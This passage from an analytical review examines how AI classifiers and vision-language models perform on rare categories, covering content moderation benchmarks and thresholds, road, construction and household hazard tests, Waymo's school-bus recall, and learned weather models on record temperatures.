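| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
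| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |
| Macro-F1 | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.500 |

The small models trail Llama Guard by five or six points on average, while Llama Guard's scores differ by 39 points between categories. Sensitive information has twice as many test prompts as self-harm but a much lower score, so small test counts alone do not explain low scores. The test counts also do not reflect real-world prevalence. Self-harm makes up 8.5% of this test, compared with 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled.

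Scarce training data does not explain the pattern well. Self-harm was the scarcest harmful category in the small models' training data, with about 1,300 of roughly 97,000 prompts, yet it was DistilBERT's second-best category. The researchers gave scarce categories extra weight in training, which probably helped.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category definitions for the lowest scores, because models of every size did badly on harmful advice. The models usually labelled such prompts safe or put them under illicit acts. Advice on laundering money, for example, could reasonably belong to either harmful category. The explanation is plausible, but the agreement between models is weak evidence for it, because the small models learned from Llama Guard's labels and would copy its blind spots. The study's harmful-advice category is also broader than the one Llama Guard uses. And the researchers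 converted the test labels from other category schemes without checking how well the results match human judgement.

The baseline, logistic regression on word counts, had a macro-F1 of 0.529, higher than any other small model. However, all 1,176 prompts in this test are harmful, so flagging harmless prompts cannot lower the score. On a separate set of 600 harmless prompts, the baseline flagged 25.2%, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard and 3.8% for Qwen2.5.

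Llama Guard flagged 73.6% of the harmful prompts in the full benchmark under at least one category. If it had the same recall and false-alarm rate on traffic that was 2.7% harmful, only about 30% of its alarms would be correct.

### Where to set the threshold

Low recall may mean that a model cannot recognise a category, or only that its threshold is too high. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives examples of both. The researchers ran several moderation systems, with a threshold of 0.5, on 1,500 AI-generated images that people had labelled. The table gives results for OpenAI's moderation model and Amazon Rekognition. The AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, does not depend on the threshold.

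| Category | OpenAI precision | OpenAI recall | OpenAI AUC | Rekognition precision | Rekognition recall | Rekognition AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 98.2% | 30.4% | 0.92 | 64.7% | 70.7% | 0.83 |
| Violence | 93.4% | 68.6% | 0.94 | 93.7% | 63.4% | 0.81 |
| Self-harm | 93.3% | 14.9% | 0.95 | 17.5% | 64.9% | 0.71 |
| Hate speech | 3.5% | 4.3% | 0.49 | 100% | 6.8% | 0.53 |
| Stereotypes | 5.2% | 8.2% | 0.47 | 0% | 0% | 0.49 |

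The percentages imply that OpenAI's model flagged 57 images as sexually explicit, 56 of them correctly, and missed 128. It flagged 15 images as self-harm and missed 80 of the 94 that were. But its AUC is high in both categories, so a lower threshold would catch many more of these images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' conclusion that the limitations persist at every threshold fits only hate speech and stereotypes, where the AUC is close to 0.5. OpenAI's model has no image category for either, so the researchers used its highest score in any category. They also counted mildly explicit images as harmful, which may have lowered recall.

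A high threshold can be reasonable when a category is rare. About 12% of the images in this test were sexually explicit, and OpenAI's model wrongly flagged one of the more than 1,300 others. If only 0.08% were explicit, about the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, the same rates would produce three wrong flags for every correct one.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If p is the probability that a post is harmful, flagging it has the lower expected cost when

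$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

If missing a suicide threat does 19 times as much harm as sending a harmless post to a human reviewer, the threshold for review should be 5%. If the platform instead deletes flagged posts and suspends their authors, a false alarm does more harm and the threshold should be higher. The rule requires the scores to be well calibrated, which is hard to check for a category with few examples.

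Meta's policy changes in early 2025 illustrate the trade-off. Engadget reports that Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes, while the prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals was still a mistake. That average covers all categories, so it is weak evidence of precision in a rare one.

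Developers also need harmless examples to choose a threshold. da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept their thresholds at 0.5 because their development set contained only harmful prompts. Tuning on that set would have lowered the thresholds, since it had no harmless prompts that could be flagged by mistake.

### Searching live traffic for rare examples

Markov and colleagues' remedy for rare categories was active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. Each round has three steps:

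1. Score a large random sample of live traffic with the current classifier.
2. Select some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Ask people to label the selected texts, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier.

To test the method, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 texts and selected about 2,000 for labelling. They then repeated the process with random selection. The table shows what share of each selection belonged to some of the categories.

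| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

At these rates, a batch of 2,000 texts would contain about 37 examples of self-harm instead of 2. After three rounds, active learning had improved the classifier more than random selection had in every category, and Markov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold for rare ones. Both versions used the same number of labels, which is good evidence that the choice of examples caused the larger improvement. The method is weaker at finding harmful content that the current classifier scores near zero, because only the random part of the selection can include it.

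When a category started with too few real examples, the team used GPT-3 to write more, much as teams in the food recall contest later did. A separate experiment compared sources of training data. The table gives average precision on live traffic, and each row uses the training data from the row above plus more.

| Training data | Self-harm | Hateful threats | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.393 | 0.165 |
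| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.093 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic | 0.621 | 0.851 | 0.443 |

Labelled live traffic produced the largest gain in all three categories. For self-harm, however, the comparison is not a fair test of synthetic data. Most of the 69,000 synthetic examples came from templates about groups of people, which the researchers wrote to stop the classifier from treating any mention of certain groups as hateful. In another test, adding a large amount of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse.

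Live traffic also helped before any of it was labelled. Markov and colleagues used it to train the model to represent public and live texts in similar ways, which raised average precision on self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Once labelled live traffic was available, the same technique added only 0.011.

### Written policies against trained classifiers

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tested general models that need few or no labelled examples. Majumdar and colleagues gave several of these models Bluesky's policy and detailed rules from one of its moderation suppliers. The last column of the table covers posts that Bluesky's own system had labelled as violations.

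| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, already labelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

All three language models found far more of the unsafe posts than Bluesky's system, which combines automated tools with human moderators. The recall figures are consistent with a total of only 24 unsafe posts, so the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.6 is two posts. The scores also combine all categories, so they do not measure how well the models detect threats or self-harm specifically.

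A test of only the posts that the platform had already caught would have greatly overstated the models' reliability. The base rate explains part of the difference, since 84% of those posts really were unsafe. The models' recall was also much higher on them, at 97% to 98%, probably because posts that one system has caught tend to be easier for another to catch.

Adding detailed rules to the short category descriptions roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from fuller policies, with average F1 for Llama 3.1 8B rising from 0.752 to 0.792. The gains were largest for violence, harassment and self-harm, where short definitions leave more room for interpretation.

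Past decisions can replace the written policy. Gemini's F1 on random Bluesky posts was 0.59 with the best selection of past decisions and 0.60 with the policy, but using past decisions took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that relies on a library of past cases. Its performance depends on the library's coverage and balance, as the paper acknowledges, and a rare category may have few cases to draw on.

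Models can also misapply a policy included in their instructions. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of online comments. Gemini found 92% of the comments with any harmful label, but when its instructions covered only harmful intent, it found just 25% of the comments labelled with it. Its accuracy on intent was still 92%, because few comments met that criterion. The intent labels came from another language model's ratings and fixed cutoffs, so some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors. On a different dataset, Gemini found 80% of the examples labelled with harmful intent.

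Comparisons between language models and trained classifiers depend heavily on whose definition of harm the test uses. Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, asked GPT-4o mini to classify YouTube videos by their titles, with up to 14 labelled examples in the prompt. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 56% for OpenAI's moderation classifier and 50% for Google's Perspective. But the harms included clickbait and addictive content, which those classifiers were not designed to detect, and language models had helped choose the labels that counted as correct. Half the videos were harmful, so the test provides little evidence about how well these systems detect rare harms.

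In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), SafePhi, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same kind of data as the test, had an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's classifier. On random Bluesky posts, however, Llama Guard did worse than the general model it was based on, with an F1 of 0.14 compared with 0.44, and the full policy did not close the gap.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. The gpt-oss-safeguard models also make many errors when they apply several policies at once. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got every policy right for only 46.3% of test items, slightly more than the 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Models that classify content by reading a written policy are therefore most attractive for categories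 with too few labels to train a good classifier.

Further training can help these models too. *CoPE* (2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to follow written policies. Its F1 score was 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, but only 73% on harassment. Researchers at Meta report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) that training a model by rewarding correct decisions can take as little as a hundredth of the labelled data that ordinary fine-tuning needs.

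Some evidence also comes from live use. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the fall the models caused.

Large models are often too slow and expensive to check every post. For self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to select relevant content, then has a larger reasoning model review it. The larger model can remove false alarms but cannot recover posts the first classifiers missed. If the first stage finds 90% of self-harm posts and the second confirms 90% of those, the system finds 81%. A rare category therefore still needs a good first classifier with a low threshold, even when a more capable model makes the final decision.

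## Hazards on roads and at work sites

A moderation system can hold a doubtful post for human review, but a driverless car has only seconds to react to a hazard. Researchers have tested whether vision–language models, which take images and text as input, can recognise dangers on roads, on construction sites and in homes. Some of these dangers are rare, while others are common but hard to see, or can be recognised only by a viewer who knows the relevant safety rule.

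### Road scenes from Bangladesh

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh. Each image has one label from a list of twelve mutually exclusive categories. Eleven are for the scene's main hazard, such as waterlogging, a damaged road surface or a bus that blocks the view, and the twelfth is for scenes with no major hazard. The models received the list but no labelled examples.

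| | Category accuracy | Category macro-F1 | Severity accuracy | High-severity scenes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.2% | 0.099 | 58.8% | 3 of 58 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.0% | 0.094 | 61.2% | 0 of 58 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 27.6% | 0.105 | 49.8% | 13 of 58 |
| Always the commonest hazard | 41.0% | 0.048 | – | – |

The most common category, rickshaws and easybikes (electric three-wheelers), has 205 images. Always choosing it would be right 41.0% of the time, more often than any of the models. This comparison slightly favours the fixed guess, because finding out which hazard is most common requires some labelled images. The fixed guess also gets only 14 more images right than Qwen does.

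Qwen put 426 of the 500 images in the rickshaw category, at least 235 of them wrongly. Its macro-F1 implies an average F1 of only about 0.05 to 0.07 across the other eleven categories.

Classifiers learn a similar bias towards large classes from unequal training data, but these models had no labelled examples from which to learn the class sizes. Al Maruf and colleagues suggest that conspicuous local vehicles dominate the models' interpretation of a scene. If a model names a rickshaw in plain view when the main hazard is a pedestrian stepping out behind it, the model has recognised the objects but misjudged which one matters most.

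Rarity in the test explains the results on timing even less well. The annotators judged the risk to be latent, meaning it might develop later, in 404 of the 500 images. Always answering "latent" would score 80.8%, but the best model scored 12.4%. MiniCPM never answered "latent" and was right about only eight images. Errors in the labels may partly explain the low scores, because timing is hard to judge from a single frame and only one person labelled each image before the review.

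The test has 58 high-severity scenes, 11.6% of the total. InternVL had the highest overall accuracy on severity but found none of these scenes, mostly because it rated scenes as medium. Its true recall for high-severity scenes is therefore unlikely to be above about 5%. MiniCPM found some of them, but it also rated too many other scenes as high.

Two of the three models ran at reduced numerical precision to save memory, so these results are weak evidence about larger models. The study also did not compare the models with a trained classifier.

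### Searching driving footage for rare objects

Al Maruf and colleagues chose their images for variety, so their counts do not show how often each hazard occurs on the road. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) provides better counts because it combines eleven existing sets of driving images without selecting unusual scenes. Annotators checked all 423,798 images for 90 rare classes, including deer, wheelchairs and firefighters, but also less urgent ones such as caravans. A class counts as rare if it seldom appears in driving footage, even if it is common in daily life, as dogs are.

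Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than one image in 1,300. Some appear in fewer than 50, or less than one in 6,800.

The test is a search task in which the user describes a class in words, such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches", and the model ranks every test image by how well it matches the description. The table gives average precision, the measure used in the chest X-ray contests, averaged over the classes in each group. None of these models was trained on the dataset.

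| Model | All 90 classes | Vehicles | Objects | Signs | Whole scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARADIO | 14.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| RADIO | 9.5% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| BLIP2 | 9.1% | 10.8% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 24.7% |

NARADIO, the best model overall, does far better than a random ranking, but a developer using it would still have to do a lot of searching. If 100 test images showed a typical class, only about 18 of them would appear in NARADIO's top 100 results.

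The main results show that rarity is not the only difficulty. RADIO compares the description with a single summary of each image, whereas NARADIO, a modified version, compares it with thousands of small patches. Both searched the same images for the same classes, so rarity was constant. Using patches almost doubled the score on objects, which typically cover an area smaller than 28 by 28 pixels, but lowered the score on whole scenes such as fog. The results group classes by type, not by frequency, so they do not show whether the 30 rarest classes score lower than the other 60.

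Fine-tuning BLIP2 on the labelled training images raised its average from 9.1% to 12.1%. Replacing the written description with five example photographs was less successful, with the best model scoring only 8.3%.

These scores are relevant to the step before training, when developers search unlabelled footage for rare examples to train on, much as OpenAI searched live user traffic for rare kinds of harmful text. They do not measure whether a car would notice a deer in front of it.

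### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. State laws require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had failed to stop for one (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

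Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After the update, a car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

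The first known case was on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The update made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way. Waymo filed the formal recall on December 10, reporting 12 citations and no collisions.

This account suggests that the fault lay mainly in how the software weighed two aims against each other, rather than in rarity. According to the news site GovTech, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so earlier versions had presumably encountered many stopped school buses. Waymo reports that this behaviour appeared only with the new release. The affected cars were also stopping or had already stopped, so they had detected a reason to stop.

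Rarity may have contributed indirectly. Waymo's tests before the release were less likely to expose the fault if they included few encounters with stopped school buses, but the recall report does not describe those tests. It also does not identify the type of model that makes the predictions, so the case is evidence about a deployed AI system and not specifically about large pretrained models.

Incidents continued after the update. The Austin school district had counted 19 since the start of the school year, including one on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The trade site The Robot Report says the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses.

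In one later incident, deferring to a human failed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, and asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

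The car's software referred the question to a person, which suggests that it had low confidence in its reading of the signals. This problem differs from the one in the recall. An unusual view of the bus could have contributed, but the preliminary account gives no cause. Asking a person was a sensible precaution, but it failed because the person gave the wrong answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

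Most incidents could have come after the update even if they had become less frequent, because only about two months separated the wide release of the faulty software from the end of the update, and the period since then has been much longer. To determine whether the update made a difference, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update.

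### Hazards on construction sites

Construction hazards also often depend on rules. A scaffold without a guardrail looks much like a safe one to someone who does not know it needs one. *SAFEBUILD-BENCH* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on images from Chinese construction sites, selected from more than 100,000 inspection records. In 2,200 of the tasks, the model had to choose the main hazard from four similar options, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for five models.

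| Model | Accuracy | Average recall over categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.7% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 43.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 38.6% | 35.9% |

Thirteen of the 15 models had higher average recall than accuracy. Only average recall weights every category equally, so these models must have done worse, on balance, on the larger categories. Cui and colleagues instead interpret the gaps between the two measures as a sign that models do well on frequent hazards and badly on rare ones.

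The result does not prove that rare hazards are easier on real sites. The researchers chose images partly because a small model was uncertain about them, so the larger categories in the test may also contain harder images.

Performance varied greatly with the type of hazard. Models did relatively well on temporary electrical equipment and lifting operations, which involve distinctive objects. They did worse on two kinds of scaffolding, where the evidence of a hazard is in small structural details, and on "safety management", which includes missing warning signs. This ranking depends partly on the task. When models had to describe the hazard in their own words, temporary electrical equipment was among the subjects they failed on most.

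Models also tended to report hazards in safe scenes. Kimi K2.5 made serious errors in 304 of the 1,114 description tasks, and 30.9% of those errors were false alarms on safe scenes. In another 52.0% of the errors, it described a plausible hazard that did not meet the experts' criteria. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B instead tended to miss hazards, which accounted for 70.7% of its 495 serious errors. These percentages are shares of each model's errors. Calculating a false-alarm rate would also require the number of safe scenes in the test.

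Doubtful labels explain some of the errors in the multiple-choice tasks. Cui and colleagues had 60 of Gemini's hardest errors rechecked, and 47 of the original labels were confirmed, so most of the errors in that sample were the model's. The other 13 are enough to lower the scores somewhat.

### Severity and timing in the home

Hazards in the home, like those in food, can be severe without being rare. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) grades severity separately in 438 videos of household robots about to cause harm. The videos were made with a video generator and a physics simulator, so the number at each severity level does not reflect how often such accidents happen.

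Models often overlooked the minor hazards. Qwen3-VL-30B did not mention the relevant object or person in 65.5% of these cases, and GPT-5.1 did not in 48.0%. Pu and colleagues attribute this to faint visual signs. In the life-threatening cases, Qwen more often noticed the objects but did not foresee the accident (17.2% of cases).

The change in errors may come partly from how Pu and colleagues classified them. They count a missed hazard as a visual error only if the danger is directly visible, and as a reasoning error only if it is latent. If latent dangers are more common in the life-threatening videos, reasoning errors will increase with severity for that reason alone.

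Every video contains a hazard, so a model that always raised an alarm would appear to detect every hazard. The table therefore also groups alarms by timing. Some came before the robot's action became dangerous, some came in time to prevent the harm, and the rest were late.

| System | Too early | In time | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 29.2% |
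| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 45.0% | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| HD-Guard | 24.9% | 15.1% | 32.2% |

Claude missed fewer hazards than the other three systems, but mainly because it raised so many early alarms. Some of those alarms may be borderline, since the annotators' first estimates of when the danger began differed by about a second on average.

Pu and colleagues built HD-Guard, in which MiniCPM-o 4.5 checks the video quickly and passes uncertain cases to the larger Qwen3-VL-30B. HD-Guard raised far fewer early alarms than MiniCPM-o alone but missed slightly more hazards. Two-stage moderation systems have a similar limitation.

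### Unusual scenes and dangerous ones

A model may also raise an alarm because a scene is unusual. In Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues' *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026), models had to judge separately whether something in each image could cause immediate harm and whether anything was out of place. The 610 generated images show scenes that are safe, unusual but harmless, dangerous but ordinary-looking, or both unusual and dangerous.

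With one example of each kind of image in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 all reached an F1 of 0.85 on hazards. The best F1 on anomalies, from any model or prompt, was 0.74. The test used equal numbers of the four kinds of image, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67 on either question. The models clearly beat that baseline on hazards, but only slightly on anomalies. In the best result on the two questions together, 23% of the answers were wrong.

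A model with an F1 of 0.85 would still raise many false alarms where hazards are rare. Gemini 3 Flash had a precision of 82% and a recall of 88%, which implies it flagged about 19% of the harmless images. If only 1% of scenes were dangerous, about 4% of its alarms would be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

The four examples reduced GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate on hazards from about 43% to about 23%, as calculated from its precision and recall. Its recall fell only slightly, from 95% to 90%. However, prompts with examples did badly on a second set of 200 images, so the benefit may not carry over to other scenes.

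Indukuri and colleagues conclude that models often mistake unusual scenes for dangerous ones, as when one model took ketchup on a person for blood. The precision scores are consistent with this conclusion but do not prove it, because they count false alarms on unusual and ordinary scenes together. If the conclusion is right, rarity can cause false alarms as well as the missed cases seen with rare diseases.

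### Seeing a hazard and reading about it

Researchers can test visual difficulty more directly by giving a model the same hazard as an image and as text. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,207 generated images of laboratories, based on 362 written scenarios. It paired each image with a structured list of the main objects, their condition and their relative positions.

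All seven models did better with the lists than with the images alone. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, one of the weaker ones, had an F1 of 0 with the images and 0.54 with the lists, even after the researchers had removed the lists' notes on which objects were flammable, breakable or otherwise risky. The scenario was the same in both cases, so its rarity cannot explain the difference.

The lists helped the models somewhat by including only the objects that mattered. Indukuri and colleagues instead used neutral captions that Gemini 3 Flash had written from the images, and most models did slightly worse with the captions than with the images. A caption can leave out the detail that makes a scene dangerous, just as the title of a food recall notice can leave out the hazard. Together, the two results suggest that much of the difficulty is in picking out the relevant detail from the image.

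Training can improve that step. Chakraborty and colleagues trained two models to write a structured list from the image before judging the hazard, and to focus on the relevant parts of the image. This nearly doubled F1 on the generated images and roughly tripled it on a small set of real ones.

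## Record-breaking weather

A record temperature is an extreme case of a rare class, because the historical data for that place and month contain nothing as high. A weather model that learns from past data therefore has no local example to learn from. In April 2026 one team reported that leading learned models did worse on records than a physics-based model. By October several other teams had disputed this conclusion, and much of the dispute is about how to score forecasts.

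### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box changes over a short step. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day, using the same equations even when the temperature passes an old record. The best-known such model is HRES, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which uses boxes about 9 km wide in 137 layers.

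A learned model has no such equations built in. Its developers usually train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics model. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, works in three steps:

1. It takes in the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points all over the globe.
2. It predicts the same quantities six hours later.
3. It uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours, and continues for ten days or more.

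During training, the developers compare each prediction with ERA5 and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. The finished model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single processor. Most learned models still depend on physics, because they start from an estimate of the current weather that forecasting centres make with the help of a physics model.

### Why training on squared error hides extremes

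Suppose the local record is 38 °C, and the weather pattern gives a 70% chance of 30 °C tomorrow and a 30% chance of 40 °C. If a model forecasts x, its expected squared error is

$$0.7\,(x-30)^2 + 0.3\,(x-40)^2$$

If the temperature has a 70% chance of being 30 °C and a 30% chance of being 40 °C, the expected squared error is smallest when the forecast is the average, 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 33 °C. The error is 21 for that forecast, compared with 30 for a forecast of 30 °C and 70 for a forecast of 40 °C. Training therefore pushes the model towards 33 °C, a temperature that will not occur. This forecast is well below the record, even though the chance of breaking the record is 30%.

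A single run of a physics model simulates one possible future, so it gives either 30 °C or 40 °C. Over many such days, single runs could forecast a record 30% of the time, which is the right frequency, though often on the wrong days. The learned model would never forecast a record, even if its estimate of the odds were perfect.

Forecasts can be too mild even when the event is in the training data. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Ennis, Barnes and colleagues (2025) ran GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, on past heatwaves in the United States. The August 2011 heatwave in the southeast fell within both models' training period, but seven days ahead both still forecast temperatures that were too low. Lack of exposure can't explain that error, though this is only one heatwave.

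### Records in 2018 and 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, Fuxi. For each of 244,450 grid cells on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells and on several days, so there were far fewer independent events.

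Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). All three learned models predicted wind better. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts and shrank after about five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

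The learned models' forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. In two-day forecasts, the errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather passed the old record. The learned models also forecast too few records, whereas HRES forecast about the right number, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. They call this a structural problem with extrapolation and expect models that forecast probabilities to have it too, because those models learn from the same data.

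### Judging only the days when a record fell

Many of these results come only from cases where a record was broken. Scoring forecasts on those cases alone rewards exaggeration. Among ten days like the one in the example, three reach 40 °C.

| Forecast | On the 3 record days | On the 7 other days | Mean squared error, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 33 °C | 7 °C too low | 3 °C too high | 21 |
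| Always 40 °C | Exactly right | 10 °C too high | 70 |

The forecast that is always 40 °C looks perfect when it is scored only on the record days, but much worse when it is scored on all ten days. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who expects to be judged only on disasters gets the best score by always predicting one.

Selection can also make errors grow with the size of the record. If possible temperatures average 33 °C but range up to 45 °C, a forecast of the average will be 7 °C too low on a 40 °C day and 12 °C too low on a 45 °C day. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument formally in *Beyond the record* and conclude that a growing error is not in itself evidence of a cap.

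Zhang and colleagues ran two checks to address the dilemma. First, they compared precision and recall, which together account for false alarms and misses, and HRES did better than the learned models. Second, they compared errors in cases where HRES and GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES again did better. Selection on observed events therefore can't explain the whole result.

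The tendency of learned models to forecast an average doesn't fully explain why HRES would have smaller errors on records either. Suppose a physics run were a random draw from the two temperatures in the example. On record days it would forecast 40 °C three times in ten and 30 °C seven times in ten, so it would also be 7 °C too low on average. Its typical (root mean square) error would be 8.4 °C, compared with 7 °C for the averaged forecast. If HRES did have smaller errors, it must have had some other advantage. It may have had better information about the coming days, it may have forecast extremes too often, or the data used to check it may have suited it better.

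### How the choice of score changes the ranking

Zhang also co-wrote a follow-up that tests some of these explanations, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compared HRES with three learned models on records set in 2022, checking all four against the same data. The table combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Heat records, recall | Heat records, precision | Wind records, recall | Wind records, precision |
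|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53% | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Aurora | 27% | 71% | 10% | 64% |
| GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 9% | 32% |
| Pangu-Weather | 18% | 50% | 4% | 24% |

HRES found more of the heat records than the learned models did, but it raised many more false alarms. It forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, while the learned models forecast 40% to 63% fewer than occurred. Part of HRES's advantage on observed heat records therefore comes from forecasting too many.

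For wind, HRES forecast almost exactly the right number of records and beat GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on both recall and precision, so exaggeration can't explain its lead. The data used to check the forecasts may have favored HRES slightly, because they come from the same forecasting system.

The researchers then ranked the same forecasts with three scores designed for extremes:

- **Squared error on observed records only.** HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind.
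- **A squared error that also counts false alarms.** HRES was clearly the worst at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best.
- **A score applied after statistical correction of each model.** HRES was best at short lead times, but no model was best throughout.

The second score also treats the two kinds of error unequally. With a record of 38 °C, forecasting 36 °C on a day that reaches 40 °C brings a penalty of 4 points, while forecasting 40 °C on a day that reaches 36 °C brings a penalty of 12. A health service that would rather issue three unnecessary heat warnings than miss one heatwave should not choose a model by this score. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly similar information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather contained the least. The rankings differed mainly because the models forecast extremes too often or too rarely, and each score penalises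 these errors differently.

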